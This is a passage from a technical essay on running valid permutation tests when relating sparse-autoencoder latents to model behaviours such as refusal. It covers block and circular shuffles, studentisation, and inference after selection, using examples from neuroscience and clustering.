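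## When behaviour labels cannot be freely shuffled

Even after label-blind selection, a permutation test is valid only if the observations are exchangeable, and data from language models often are not. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) points out that every way of shuffling builds in assumptions about the null hypothesis. For example, shuffling 200 labels freely assumes that, if a latent is unrelated to refusal, any label could equally well have gone with any prompt.

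When that assumption is false, a more restricted shuffle may still work. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) gives the general rule that the test keeps its error level if the shuffles form a group and none of them changes the distribution of the data under the null hypothesis. The researcher therefore needs shuffles that break the link between the latent and the label but preserve the rest of the data's structure.

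| Data | What free shuffling does | Shuffle to use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Many tokens from one document, with one label per document | Too many false positives | Shuffle the labels of whole documents |
| Prompts from one template, or repeated samples from one prompt | Usually too many false positives | Swap whole blocks of labels |
| Matched pairs of prompts | Too few rejections | Swap labels within pairs |
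| Text or transcripts in order | Too many false positives | Shift the labels along the sequence |
| Topic, length or answer affects both latent and label | Rejections that may reflect only the third variable | Shuffle within groups that share its value |
| Prompts written while watching the latent | Too many false positives, by an unknown amount | None |

### Tokens from one document

Suppose a researcher has 100 documents of 100 tokens each. Half the documents are refusals, and every token takes its document's label. A latent is unrelated to refusal, but its activations on any two tokens from the same document have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because a document tends to stay on one subject. The researcher treats the 10,000 tokens as separate observations and shuffles their labels.

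If one token's activity has variance σ², the total over a document of m tokens with correlation ρ has variance

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the factor in brackets is 10.9. Shuffling single tokens mixes the documents together, which removes the second term and leaves a variance of only mσ². The true variance of the difference between refusals and compliances is therefore 10.9 times the variance estimated from the shuffles. The 10,000 tokens carry as much information about that difference as 10,000/10.9, or about 917, independent tokens.

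A test at the 5% level would reject the null hypothesis for this latent about 55% of the time. A Bonferroni correction doesn't fix the problem, because it requires valid p-values. If the researcher tests 10,000 unrelated latents of this kind, about 1,700 will pass the corrected threshold.

Shuffling the 100 document labels fixes the problem because all tokens in a document then keep the same label. An equivalent method is to average the latent over each document and analyse the 100 averages. Longer documents would add little information. With 1,000 tokens in each document, the 100,000 tokens would provide about as much information as 991 independent tokens. Spreading the original 10,000 tokens over 1,000 documents would make them equivalent to about 5,300 independent tokens.

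Having few documents also limits how small the p-value can be. If ten of twenty documents are refusals, there are 184,756 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0000054. This is just above the Bonferroni threshold for 10,000 latents, so no latent can pass, however many tokens the documents contain.

### Templates and repeated samples

Labels can also vary within a block, meaning a set of related observations such as the prompts from one template. If the blocks have equal size, the variance factor becomes

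$$1+(m-1)\,\rho_X\,\rho_Y,$$

where ρ_X is the correlation between two observations of the latent in the same block, and ρ_Y is the same for the labels. In the document example, ρ_Y is 1.

Suppose 200 prompts come from ten templates, with 20 prompts each. Some templates provoke more refusals than others, and the latent responds more strongly to some templates' wording. With only ten templates, these two patterns can easily coincide by chance. If ρ_X and ρ_Y are both 0.5, the factor is 5.75 and a nominal 5% test rejects about 40% of the time. Instead of shuffling labels individually, the researcher should move each template's 20 labels together to another template. This requires templates with equal numbers of prompts, or at least several templates of each size.

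If a researcher samples 20 responses to each of 50 prompts and measures the latent before each response begins, all 20 responses to a prompt have the same activation, so ρ_X takes its maximum value of 1. The researcher can then replace each prompt's 20 labels with its refusal rate and shuffle the 50 rates across prompts. If the researcher instead measures the latent during the response, shuffling labels within each prompt tests only whether the latent distinguishes refusals from compliances to the same prompt.

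Ignoring blocks can also hide a real effect. *A quick intro to block permutations and bootstraps for analyzing hierarchical data* simulates ten cells from each of six mice, with a drug applied to half of each mouse's cells. Differences between mice account for about 65% of the variation, but they affect treated and untreated cells equally. An ordinary regression gives a p-value of 0.10, while a permutation test that shuffles treatment labels only within each mouse gives 0.009. The formula's ρ_Y is negative here because if one cell is treated, another from the same mouse is less likely to be.

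The same problem affects benchmarks in which several questions refer to one passage. For these, Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within a passage. Clustered standard errors rely on a large-sample approximation, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points. A block permutation test avoids this approximation but still needs enough blocks. For the theorem on clustering and testing with one dataset, the independent draws must also be whole blocks instead of prompts.

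### Matched prompt pairs

Researchers often write prompts in pairs with opposite labels, such as a harmful request and a harmless version with nearly the same wording. Most of what determines a latent's activation is the same for both prompts in a pair. Shuffling the labels freely ignores this pairing, so the large differences between pairs count as noise in the comparison.

With 100 pairs and a correlation of 0.8 within pairs, the true variance of the difference in means is a fifth of what free shuffling suggests. After a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 latents, free shuffling detects a latent only if its average differs between the two kinds of prompt by about 0.7 standard deviations. Swapping labels within pairs lowers this to about 0.3. A two-sided test needs at least 19 pairs to reach the corrected threshold. If the labels record the model's actual behaviour, only pairs with different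 responses count, because swapping identical labels changes nothing.

When a coin toss decides which member of each pair receives the treatment in an experiment, the random assignment makes it valid to swap labels within pairs, as Ritzwoller and colleagues explain. But prompts are not randomly assigned to be harmful or harmless. If the harmless versions are always a few words longer, a latent that tracks length will pass the within-pair test. Swapping labels within pairs therefore controls only for properties that the two prompts share.

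### Text and transcripts in order

In a long transcript, the label may stay the same for many tokens, for example while a model is writing code. Latents can also stay active for long stretches. Suppose neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.9 in both the latent and the label, and that this correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further token. If the latent and the label are unrelated, the variance of their sample correlation is about 9.5 times what it would be under free shuffling, so a nominal 5% test based on free shuffling rejects more than half of the time.

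A circular shift slides the whole list of labels along the transcript and moves the labels that run off the end to the beginning. This preserves nearly all the runs in both series while breaking their alignment. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC** (2026) notes that the test is valid only if these shifts don't change the distribution under the null, and that with L positions the p-value can't be smaller than 1/L. A transcript of 2,000 tokens therefore can't give a p-value below 0.0005. With ten such transcripts, the researcher can shift each one separately, which gives far more combinations of shifts.

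The main requirement is stationarity, which means that the statistical properties of the series don't change over time. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) compares the middle section of one series with sections of the other, shifted by up to N steps in each direction, so neither series has to be wrapped around. Only the shifted series has to be stationary.

Harris shows that the unshifted position, one of 2N + 1, has at most a 1/(N + 1) chance of giving the strongest association. This chance can be almost twice the 1/(2N + 1) that would apply if all the positions were equally likely to give the strongest. Among any N + 1 consecutive positions, every two are within N steps of each other, so at most one can have a stronger association than all others within N steps of it. Stationarity gives each position the same chance of being that one, so the chance for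 any position is at most 1/(N + 1).

Harris tried the shift test on 1,000 simulated pairs of independent series, each 300 steps long. A standard test that treats the steps as independent usually rejected independence between the two series. With N = 19 and a 5% level, the shift test rejected it 10 times. When the series were related, the shift test rejected independence 869 times out of 1,000.

Liang, Dyson and colleagues (2025), in *False positive control in time series coincidence detection*, prove that circular shifts are approximately valid if both series are stationary, distant parts of each series are nearly independent, and changing a short stretch of data hardly changes the test statistic. The last condition matters because the wrap-around creates an artificial join. Their proof adds a small safety margin to the p-value, although their simulations gave almost the same results without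 it. The simulated tests controlled false positives well when dependence faded quickly, but less well when it lasted through much of the series.

Conversations are often not stationary. If a user becomes more insistent, refusals may become more common towards the end, and any latent that tracks the length of the conversation may also become more active. A shift moves the late refusals to the start and breaks this shared trend, so the original alignment looks unusual. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) presents a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, as a case where ordinary shuffling fails but shuffling the independent steps is valid. With many transcripts of equal length, it is safer to give each transcript the complete label sequence of another. This keeps the trends in place and requires only that the transcripts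 be exchangeable.

### How null schemes behaved in neural recordings

Researchers can measure whether a shuffling scheme works on real data. In *INTENSE*, Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026) did this for a method that searches for neurons related to behaviour, a problem much like the search for latents. They recorded 16 mice in 64 sessions of about ten minutes and tested every neuron against 17 behavioural variables, such as position, speed and contact with objects. The fluorescent signal that shows a neuron's activity takes a second or two to fade, so successive measurements are strongly correlated.

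The first analysis used simulated recordings in which 5% of the neuron–behaviour pairs were truly related. Tests that treated the measurements as independent detected most of these pairs, but on average only 6–13% of the pairs they detected were truly related.

INTENSE uses circular shifts instead. Because the signal lags behind behaviour, it also tries delays of up to two seconds in either direction and keeps the delay with the strongest association. It does not repeat this search on the shuffled data. To see how much this mattered, Pospelov and colleagues ran the full procedure on data with no real link between neurons and behaviour. At a threshold of p < 0.001, a valid test should accept at most one pair in 1,000.

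| Source of unrelated data | Accepted per 1,000 pairs, no delay search | With delay search | With delay search and a minimum effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour shifted by 25–75% of the session | 1.4 | 5.1 | 0.45 |
| One mouse's neurons with another mouse's behaviour | 1.8 | 6.4 | 0.60 |
| Simulated neurons with no selectivity | 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.06 |

Circular shifts alone gave close to the intended false-positive rate, but searching for the best delay raised the number of false positives about fourfold. This search uses the labels to select a delay, so repeating it in every shuffle would have accounted for the selection. Pospelov and colleagues instead required at least 0.04 bits of information above the chance level. This brought the overall rate below one in 1,000, although the rate for position and direction still exceeded that in at least one of the three conditions. The researchers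 estimate that 2–3% of the 9,598 pairs they accepted in the real data are false.

The second row is the most informative check because pairing two mice keeps the starts of their sessions aligned, so trends over a session can still produce false positives. The first row cannot reveal these false positives, because shifting the behaviour by a large amount destroys any trend that neurons and behaviour share over a session. The two rates are similar, which suggests that shared trends were not a major problem here. An interpretability researcher could run the same check by pairing each transcript's activations with another transcript's labels, repeating the whole analysis, and counting the latents it reports.

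### Topic, length and answer

Sometimes the labels are exchangeable and the test is valid, but it doesn't test the relationship of interest. Suppose half of 200 prompts are about weapons and half about cooking. The model refuses 80% of the weapons prompts and 20% of the cooking prompts. A latent that responds to violent language is active on the same percentage of each, but within each topic it is unrelated to refusal. Over all 200 prompts, its correlation with refusal is 0.36, which is significant even after a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 latents. The latent and refusal are dependent, but only because both depend on the topic.

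To remove the effect of topic, the researcher can shuffle labels only among prompts on the same topic. Every shuffle then keeps 80 refusals among the weapons prompts and 20 among the cooking prompts. The shuffled correlations also average 0.36, so the original value is no longer unusual. The null hypothesis is now that the latent and refusal are independent within each topic.

If a model is wrong more often when it answers "A" to a multiple-choice question, a latent for the letter A will correlate with errors, so the researcher should shuffle labels only among questions to which the model gave the same answer. Length can be handled the same way, but it has to be divided into ranges, and some of its effect will remain within a wide range. Narrow ranges leave fewer prompts to exchange, and a range in which the model always refuses contributes nothing to the test.

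This works only for recorded variables. Pospelov and colleagues faced the same limitation when they asked which neurons respond to several behaviours. After they accounted for correlations among the behaviours, the number of such neurons fell from 1,480 to 868. Most of that reduction came from rules they had set for overlapping behaviours, such as counting freezing instead of rest, and from a check on where each neuron was active. In 92.7% of the 260 remaining pairs of related behaviours, both associations held after the statistical adjustment. How much of an association a confounder explains may therefore depend heavily on the researcher's definitions.

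### Prompts written while watching the latent

A researcher may write a few prompts, see which ones activate a latent, and write more like them. Even a mild version of this inflates the error rate. If the researcher adds 20 prompts at a time, tests after each batch, and stops as soon as p ≤ 0.05 or the total reaches 200, the chance of a false positive is about 19%.

A researcher can correct for a known number of tests, but not for how earlier results shape later prompts. Suppose the researcher wrote the fifty-first prompt because of the results from the first fifty. With different labels, the researcher would have written a different prompt, so the study could not have produced the shuffled dataset. A fair comparison would require repeating the researcher's decisions for every shuffle. The practical solution is to treat these prompts as exploration, then collect a new set by a rule fixed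 in advance.

### Independence is not the same as equal means

Freely shuffling the labels tests whether a latent is independent of the label, but researchers usually report a more specific claim, such as "this latent is more active when the model refuses". The two differ because a latent can have the same mean activation in both groups and still depend on the label.

Suppose there are 200 refusals and 1,800 compliances. The latent is active on half of the compliances, with strength 1, and on a tenth of the refusals, with strength 5. Its mean is 0.5 in both groups, but its variance is 0.25 among the compliances and 2.25 among the refusals. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, give the large-sample theory for this situation. If the groups have sizes m and n and variances σ₁² and σ₂², the difference between their means has variance

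$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_2^2}{n}, \qquad\text{but shuffling gives about}\qquad \frac{\sigma_1^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_2^2}{m}.$$

Shuffling in effect divides each group's variance by the size of the other group. Here the true variance of the difference in means is 0.0114 and the shuffled variance is 0.0025, so a 5% test rejects about 36% of the time. Rejecting independence is correct each time, because the groups have different variances. But their means are equal, and the latent still appears more active during refusals in half of the rejections and less active in the other half. If the larger group had the larger variance, the test would reject too rarely.

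Sparse latents are especially prone to this. When a latent is rarely active, its variance is roughly its mean times its typical strength when active. If the latent is active less often but more strongly in one group than in another, the two groups can have equal means but very different variances.

The repair is to studentise the statistic, which means dividing it by an estimate of its own standard error:

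$$S=\frac{\bar X_1-\bar X_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/m+s_2^2/n}}.$$

The researcher recomputes both the difference and the standard error after each shuffle. In large samples, S then has the same distribution for the original and shuffled data whenever the means are equal. Studentising also keeps the test exact when the two groups have identical distributions. Using equal numbers of refusals and compliances also solves the problem for means, because the two formulas then give the same value.

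Chung and Romano also simulated tests of medians, where equal group sizes are not enough to make the ordinary permutation test valid. For two normal distributions with the same median but different spreads, the ordinary test at the 5% level rejected 22% of the time with 401 observations in each group, while the studentised test rejected 5.3% of the time. But with groups of 13 and 21, the studentised test rejected 14.6% of the time. Studentising may therefore need much more data to work for a latent that is active on only a few refusals, particularly at the very small thresholds that a Bonferroni correction requires.

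Correlations have a similar problem when the label is a score. Suppose a latent is active on 5% of texts, and that a harm score has the same average on those texts as on the rest but four times its overall variance, perhaps because the latent responds to a subject that people discuss either very responsibly or very irresponsibly. The correlation is zero, but a 5% permutation test rejects about 32% of the time. DiCiccio and Romano showed in 2017 how to correct this, and Ritzwoller and colleagues describe their method. It divides the sample correlation by a number τ̂, whose square is

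$$\hat\tau^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{x_i-\bar x}{s_x}\right)^2\left(\frac{y_i-\bar y}{s_y}\right)^2.$$

Here x is the latent's activity, y is the harm score, and s_x and s_y are their standard deviations over the n texts. If the latent and the score are independent, τ̂ is close to 1 and the correction makes little difference. In the example, τ̂ is about 2. *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (2020) reports that the correction works quite well in simulations with small and moderate samples. But the theory requires finite fourth moments, so a latent with rare but very large activations is again a difficult case.

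### Labels from the network's own output

In many studies, the label is something the network itself did, such as refusing a request. If the model always picks its most likely next token, the prompt's activations determine the whole response. Unless the latents capture none of the relevant information in those activations, refusal must then depend on the latents jointly, so we learn little by rejecting the hypothesis at the top of the tree. The hypotheses about clusters and single latents are still worth testing, because refusal may not depend on every part of the network.

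A trivial association can also arise if the latent and the label are computed from the same words. Suppose a program labels a response as a refusal when it contains "I'm sorry", and the researcher averages each latent over the response. A latent that detects apologies will correlate almost perfectly with the refusal label. The permutation test is valid and its rejection is correct, but the association follows from how the label was defined. Measuring latents on the last token before the response removes this overlap, and a positive result then means the latent predicts what the model will do.

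If another language model assigns the labels, its biases become part of Y. A judge that tends to label short answers as refusals will create an association between refusal and any latent that tracks length. Shuffling labels only among responses of similar length would reduce this effect, as would having people check a sample of the labels.

### Which population the result describes

Shuffling prompts treats the network as fixed. A small p-value is evidence that a latent is related to refusal in this network, for prompts like those in the sample. It is not evidence about another model, or about the same model retrained from a different random starting point, because the study observed only one training run. If all the prompts come from ten templates, a claim about new templates is likewise based on ten observations.

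Pospelov and colleagues' results show how much the choice of unit can matter. They compared how often neurons followed behaviour by more than about three quarters of a second with how often the delay was close to zero. The p-value for the difference was 0.0002 with the 64 sessions as units and 0.044 with the 16 mice as units. The second p-value is the relevant one for a claim about mice in general, because sessions from the same mouse are not independent.

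The same reasoning applies to comparisons between models. If a researcher fine-tunes one copy of a model on harmful advice and another on harmless advice, then runs 10,000 prompts through each, every activation from a given copy has the same label. For a claim about the effect of the training data, the copies are the blocks. The two labels can be assigned to the two copies in only two ways, so the p-value cannot be below 0.5. Five copies of each kind would allow 252 assignments and a p-value as low as 0.004. If each copy has its own SAE, the latents will not correspond one to one, so the researcher would also need a measure that is comparable across copies, such as how accurately the best latent predicts refusal on held-out prompts.

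## Valid tests after the labels have guided the selection

Suppose a researcher has 500 prompts with refusal labels and 16,000 latents, and uses the labels to select some of the latents. Shuffling the labels and retesting only the selected latents is invalid, because different labels would have led the researcher to select different latents. Label-blind clustering avoids this, but many steps of interpretability research need the labels. The researcher can still get a valid result by repeating the selection in every shuffle, testing on prompts not used for selection, accounting for how the selection changed the test, or using a bound that covers every possible selection.

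### Repeating the whole search in every shuffle

A permutation test works with any statistic, including the result of a long search. The researcher writes the search as a program that takes the activations and labels and returns one number, such as the largest absolute correlation between any latent and refusal. The program runs once with the real labels and, say, 999 times with shuffled labels. The rank of the real result among all 1,000 results gives the p-value. Every shuffled run repeats the full search, so the search gives the real labels no advantage.

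If the 16,000 latents have roughly normal activity and are unrelated to refusal and to each other, the largest correlation in a shuffled run is typically about 0.18, and it exceeds 0.207 in 5% of runs. A Bonferroni correction gives almost the same threshold, but it needs at least 319,999 shuffles because each latent's p-value has to be as small as 0.05/16,000. The largest-correlation test uses one set of shuffles for all latents, and 999 shuffles take about 16 million correlations. Its threshold also adjusts for correlations between latents. If the 16,000 latents were 4,000 groups of four exact copies, the threshold would fall to about 0.194, while Bonferroni's would stay the same.

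The same method covers choosing a layer, tuning a penalty or fitting a probe, as long as the program repeats these steps for each shuffle. It doesn't work when a person selects features by reading labelled examples, because nobody can start afresh for each of 999 shuffles. A language model could do the reading instead, but it would have to reread the examples for every shuffle.

### What the winner's p-value supports

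Suppose the program fits a probe that keeps 20 latents, and the probe's accuracy has a p-value of 0.001. This result rejects only the complete null, in which refusal is independent of all 16,000 latents together. One latent might account for all of the accuracy while the other 19 entered the probe by chance. To make a claim about each latent, the researcher has to compare that latent's correlation with the largest correlation over all 16,000 latents in each shuffle, as in the Westfall–Young correction.

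Even then, strong control needs a further condition such as subset pivotality, which here means that shuffling the labels doesn't change the joint distribution of the truly unrelated latents' correlations with refusal. *Selection of a Model of Cerebral Activity for fMRI Group Data Analysis* (2010) gives a short proof that this condition is enough. A false positive occurs when the largest correlation among the unrelated latents exceeds the threshold. Under subset pivotality, the shuffles give the right probability for this event. That probability is at most 5%, because the largest correlation among the unrelated latents can't exceed the largest among all the latents.

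Romano and Wolf's *Exact and Approximate Stepdown Methods for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* gives an example of how testing can fail without such a condition. The noise in one statistic grows rapidly with the true effect behind another. When neither effect exists, both statistics have ordinary noise and the threshold is correct. When only the second effect exists, the first statistic becomes so noisy that the procedure rejects the first null hypothesis, which is true, almost half the time.

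Correlations with a label are usually safer, because each one depends only on the label and a single latent. *Permutation in genetic association studies with covariates* (2016) argues on these grounds that subset pivotality holds for tests of genetic markers. Shuffling the labels, though, also requires the unrelated latents to be jointly independent of the label. Suppose two latents are each independent of refusal, but are always equal when the model complies and independent of each other when it refuses. With 100 refusals and 400 compliances, most of the noise in a difference between group means comes from the refusals. The two latents' differences therefore have a true correlation of 0.2, whereas shuffling gives 0.8. The threshold for this pair is slightly too low, and the FWER is about 6% instead of 5%. The excess would be larger with many such latents.

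*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) points out that subset pivotality is sufficient but not necessary. Romano and Wolf replace it with requirements that correspond to the single-step and monotonicity conditions for step-by-step rejection. Monotonicity here means that the threshold never falls when latents are added. This holds if every latent uses the same shuffles, because adding latents cannot lower the maximum in any shuffle. Recomputing the maximum after each round of rejections requires storing every latent's result for every shuffle, which takes about 64 megabytes for 999 shuffles and 16,000 latents.

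### The topological-interaction study

In a recent study of neural networks, not keeping these results caused a problem. Majhi (2026), in *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, measured how much the activations for two classes of images, such as cats and dogs, overlap at each layer. For a range of ball sizes, the method places a ball around every activation and computes a topological summary of the region where the two classes' balls intersect. Majhi then shuffled the class labels 199 times and tested whether the overlap was smaller with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

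Before measuring the overlap, Majhi reduced the activations to five dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. This step did not use the labels, so the permutation tests remained exact. On 500 datasets with shuffled labels, the test for separation rejected the null hypothesis 6.4% of the time at the 5% level, which is within the range expected by chance.

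With 199 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.0011 and could never find a significant pair. Majhi used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which can reject once five pairs reach the minimum p-value. Majhi notes that procedures that use the relationships between tests need permutation results aligned across the whole family of tests, and that these were not kept.

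Aligned shuffles would be useful for following one pair of classes through the layers. A network computes each layer from the one before, so if the labels are independent of the activations at one layer, they are independent of all later layers jointly. A maximum-statistic test across layers therefore has strong control, and its smallest corrected p-value would be 0.005 however many layers there were. Comparing all 45 pairs of classes is harder. If cats and dogs have the same distribution but birds differ from both, shuffling all the classes together mixes birds into the comparison of cats with dogs. Romano and Wolf discuss the same problem for treatments compared with a control. Shuffling only the groups being compared avoids this mixing, but the threshold may then fall as the set of hypotheses grows.

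Training a network can also be a form of selection that uses the labels. Majhi trained a network to memorise random labels for its training images, then tested whether the random classes were separated on the same images. The test found 0, 1 and 1 of the 45 pairs of classes separated in the first three stages of the network, but all 45 in the last stage. This result correctly shows that the network had memorised the labels, but its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. To test whether the classes differ in general, a researcher would have to retrain the network for each shuffle of the labels or use new images.

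The choice of statistic caused another problem. Majhi ran 12,375 tests comparing the overlap at successive points in training, and the raw measure gave 5,633 significant changes. All 1,125 significant changes in the first pass through the training data were increases, even though the classes were separating overall. The raw measure has units of length, so it grew as the activations spread out. After Majhi divided out the scale, 2,707 changes were significant, and 2,026 of them were decreases. Comparing raw latent activations before and after fine-tuning could mislead in the same way if fine-tuning changes their overall size.

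### Selecting on some prompts and testing on others

Splitting the data allows any kind of selection, including reading labelled examples. The researcher might use 250 of the 500 prompts to rank latents, read texts and choose 20 latents, then test those 20 on the other 250. If the prompts are independent, chance correlations in the first half don't carry over to the second, so an ordinary permutation test is valid and the Bonferroni correction only has to cover 20 tests. A latent then needs a correlation of about 0.19 in the second half to be significant. If the researcher reports the second-half correlations of all 20 latents, those estimates are also free of selection bias.

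Splitting the data reduces power. Suppose one latent has a true correlation of 0.25 with refusal. A test of all 16,000 latents on all 500 prompts detects it about 85% of the time. With the split, the latent has a 78% chance of ranking in the top 20 on the first half and an 84% chance of passing the test on the second, so the researcher detects it only about 65% of the time.

A single split also makes the result depend on which prompts happened to fall in which half. Mandozzi and Bühlmann, in *Hierarchical Testing in the High-Dimensional Setting with Correlated Variables*, reduce this dependence by splitting many times. In a version for single latents, the procedure is:

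1. Divide the prompts at random into two halves and select latents on one half.
2. Test the selected latents on the other half and multiply each p-value by the number selected. Give every other latent a p-value of 1.
3. Repeat for, say, 100 random splits.
4. For each latent, take the median of its 100 p-values and double it.

Doubling the median is enough even though the splits reuse the same prompts. If the doubled median is at most 0.05, at least half of the p-values are at most 0.025. A valid p-value for an unrelated latent is that small at most 2.5% of the time, so on average at most 2.5% of the 100 p-values are that small. The chance that at least half of them are that small is therefore at most 0.025/0.5, or 5%. Applying the same argument to the multiplied p-values and adding up the bounds over all unrelated latents shows that the method controls the FWER.

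The researcher can also use another quantile by dividing the γ-quantile by γ, so the 10% quantile is multiplied by 10. Trying every γ and keeping the smallest result breaks the guarantee, but Mandozzi and Bühlmann show that multiplying that result by 1 − ln γ_min restores it, where γ_min is the smallest γ tried. With their usual γ_min of 0.05, the factor is about 4.

Their own hypotheses concern regression coefficients, so they must assume that each selection includes every variable with a nonzero coefficient, except with a small probability δ. With B splits, the FWER is at most α + Bδ, so 100 splits and δ = 0.001 raise the bound from 5% to 15%. Tests of simple association don't need this assumption, because a latent's null hypothesis doesn't depend on which other latents the researcher selects. Repeated splitting doesn't help when a person does the selecting, because after the first few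 splits that person has read nearly all the prompts.

### Keeping near-copies on one side of the split

A random split fails if the two halves contain near-copies of the same prompts. Suppose the 500 prompts come from 25 templates, and a random split puts 10 prompts from each template in each half. Both refusal and the latents vary between templates, with a correlation of 0.5 between prompts from the same template. Some of the 16,000 latents unrelated to refusal will, by chance, be most active on the templates that provoke the most refusals. These latents rank highest in the first half, and they correlate with refusal again in the second because the templates are the same. The best of them would typically have a correlation of about 0.3 with refusal in the second half, well above the threshold of 0.19.

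The researcher should instead keep each template entirely in one half, and do the same with each document, each conversation and each set of paraphrases of a single question. The test on the second half must also shuffle whole templates, so it will have little power with only 12 or 13 of them.

### How reusing the held-out prompts weakens the guarantee

The held-out half gives a valid test only as long as its results don't influence what the researcher tests on it next. Suppose the researcher tests 20 latents that are unrelated to refusal on the 250 held-out prompts, and none passes. The researcher then reverses the sign of every latent that had a negative correlation and averages all 20 into a "refusal score". If the latents are independent, this score has a correlation of about 0.23 with refusal on the same 250 prompts, and a p-value of about 0.0003, only because the researcher used those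 prompts to choose the signs.

Reuse does less harm if the researcher learns only whether anything passed. Suppose a colleague keeps the held-out prompts and reports "pass" or "fail" for each proposed set of latents, and the researcher proposes another set only after a failure. At each new proposal, the researcher knows only that every earlier one failed, so the first half of the data determines the whole sequence of proposals. If the researcher plans in advance for up to ten rounds, testing each at an FWER of 0.5% keeps the overall FWER at or below 5%. Testing each at 5% could raise it to about 40%. Collecting new prompts is simpler when possible, and e-values, a measure of evidence, are suited to testing as the prompts arrive.

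### Conditioning on the selection

Instead of setting prompts aside, the researcher can calculate how the selection changes the distribution of the test statistic. Suppose the researcher ranks 16,000 independent latents by z-score, which is the correlation divided by its standard error, and tests only the winner. If the winner were unrelated to refusal, its z-score would be a random draw from the part of the normal distribution beyond the runner-up. With z₁ for the winner and z₂ for the runner-up, ignoring signs, the p-value is

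$$p=\frac{P(|Z|\ge z_1)}{P(|Z|\ge z_2)}.$$

If the winner has a z-score of 4.8, the conditional p-value is 0.016 when the runner-up has a z-score of 3.9 and 0.38 when the runner-up has 4.6. A Bonferroni correction gives 0.025 in both cases. Conditioning can therefore lose power when several latents are strongly related to refusal, because the winner's z-score is then only slightly higher than the runner-up's.

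Valid testing is harder when a researcher clusters prompts by their activations, then reports which latents differ between the clusters. Even a single latent with no structure will appear to differ. If its values on 500 prompts come from one normal distribution and the researcher splits them at the median, the two groups' means differ by 1.6 standard deviations, and the usual t-statistic is about 30. Shuffling the group labels doesn't help, because the researcher computed them from the activations under test. Held-out prompts have the same problem. But testing whether the model refuses more often in one group than in the other is valid, because the researcher didn't use the refusal labels to form the groups.

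If the question really is whether the groups differ in their activations, the test has to account for the clustering. In their work on hierarchical clustering, Gao and colleagues ask what share of the datasets that would produce the same two clusters would also have cluster means at least as far apart. To make this computable, they hold everything in the data fixed except the distance φ between the two means. They then work out the set S of distances at which the algorithm would still find the same clusters. The p-value is

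$$p=P\big(\varphi\ge\varphi_{\text{observed}}\ \big|\ \varphi\in S\big),\qquad \varphi\sim\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n_1}+\tfrac{1}{n_2}}\;\chi_q,$$

where n₁ and n₂ are the cluster sizes, q is the number of variables and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The distribution χ_q is that of the length of a vector of q independent standard normal numbers.

In one of their examples with two variables, the observed distance is 4, and the algorithm finds the same clusters at any distance of at least 2.8. If the factor in front of χ_q were 1, the ordinary p-value would be 0.0003 and the corrected one 0.017. Most of the apparent evidence would come from the algorithm reporting only clusters that are far apart.

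The method assumes that all the measurements have independent normal noise with the same known variance. SAE latents violate this assumption badly because they are zero on most text and have very different scales. Holding so much of the data fixed can also reduce power.

Wu, Bien and Panigrahi (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence*, make the test more powerful by adding randomness to the clustering. The usual algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. Theirs chooses each merge M at random, with probability proportional to

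$$\exp\big(-d(M)/\tau\big),$$

where d(M) is the distance between the two clusters and τ sets the amount of randomness. For any hypothetical distance between the means, they can calculate the probability that the algorithm would have made the observed merges, and they use this probability as a weight. In the method of Gao and colleagues, by contrast, a dataset that would have produced different clusters counts for nothing. The weighted version also works with any standard measure of distance between clusters and does not require the variance to be known, although it still assumes independent normal noise with equal variance.

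Wu and colleagues report substantially more power than earlier conditional methods in simulations. They also measured how the added randomness affected cluster quality on 500 simulated datasets, each with 30 points in two well-separated clusters. With a little randomness, the clusters were about as good as usual, but their quality fell suddenly when τ reached a quarter of the average distance between the clusters available to merge. The randomness also means that rerunning the algorithm gives somewhat different clusters. If a researcher reruns it until the clusters look right, the p-value doesn't account for that selection.

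Conditioning is also possible when a neural network makes the selection. Many networks consist of piecewise-linear units, so as the input moves along a straight line, the output changes linearly between a finite number of breakpoints. One can therefore compute which inputs on the line lead to the same selection. Ichiro Takeuchi and co-authors have used this property to test image regions that a network selected. The method assumes that the noise in the input is normally distributed, which may be reasonable for pixels but has no obvious counterpart for words.

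### Bounds that hold for every selection at once

Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, let the researcher, rather than the procedure, choose any set of latents after seeing the results. The procedure then gives an upper limit on how many of them are false findings. For example, if the latents ranked second, third and fourth share a theme, the researcher can choose those three and ignore the first.

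The limits come from closed testing. For every set of latents, the researcher tests the hypothesis that no latent in the set is related to refusal. Closed testing rejects a set only if the test rejects that set and every larger set containing it. Let T be the set of all latents unrelated to refusal. With probability at least 95%, the test does not reject T. Closed testing then cannot reject any set of unrelated latents, because T contains every such set.

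Suppose the researcher chooses a set R, and the largest subset of R that closed testing fails to reject has t members. If R contained more than t unrelated latents, closed testing would have rejected a set made up entirely of unrelated latents. That can happen only if the test rejects T, so as long as it does not, R contains at most t false findings. The same condition covers every R at once, so the researcher can look at as many sets as they like and report any of them.

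In an example by Goeman and Solari with three hypotheses, closed testing rejects the first. It rejects neither the second nor the third individually, but it does reject the hypothesis that both are true. The researcher can then claim that at least one of those two effects is real, without knowing which. Researchers often face this situation with latents that are near-copies of each other.

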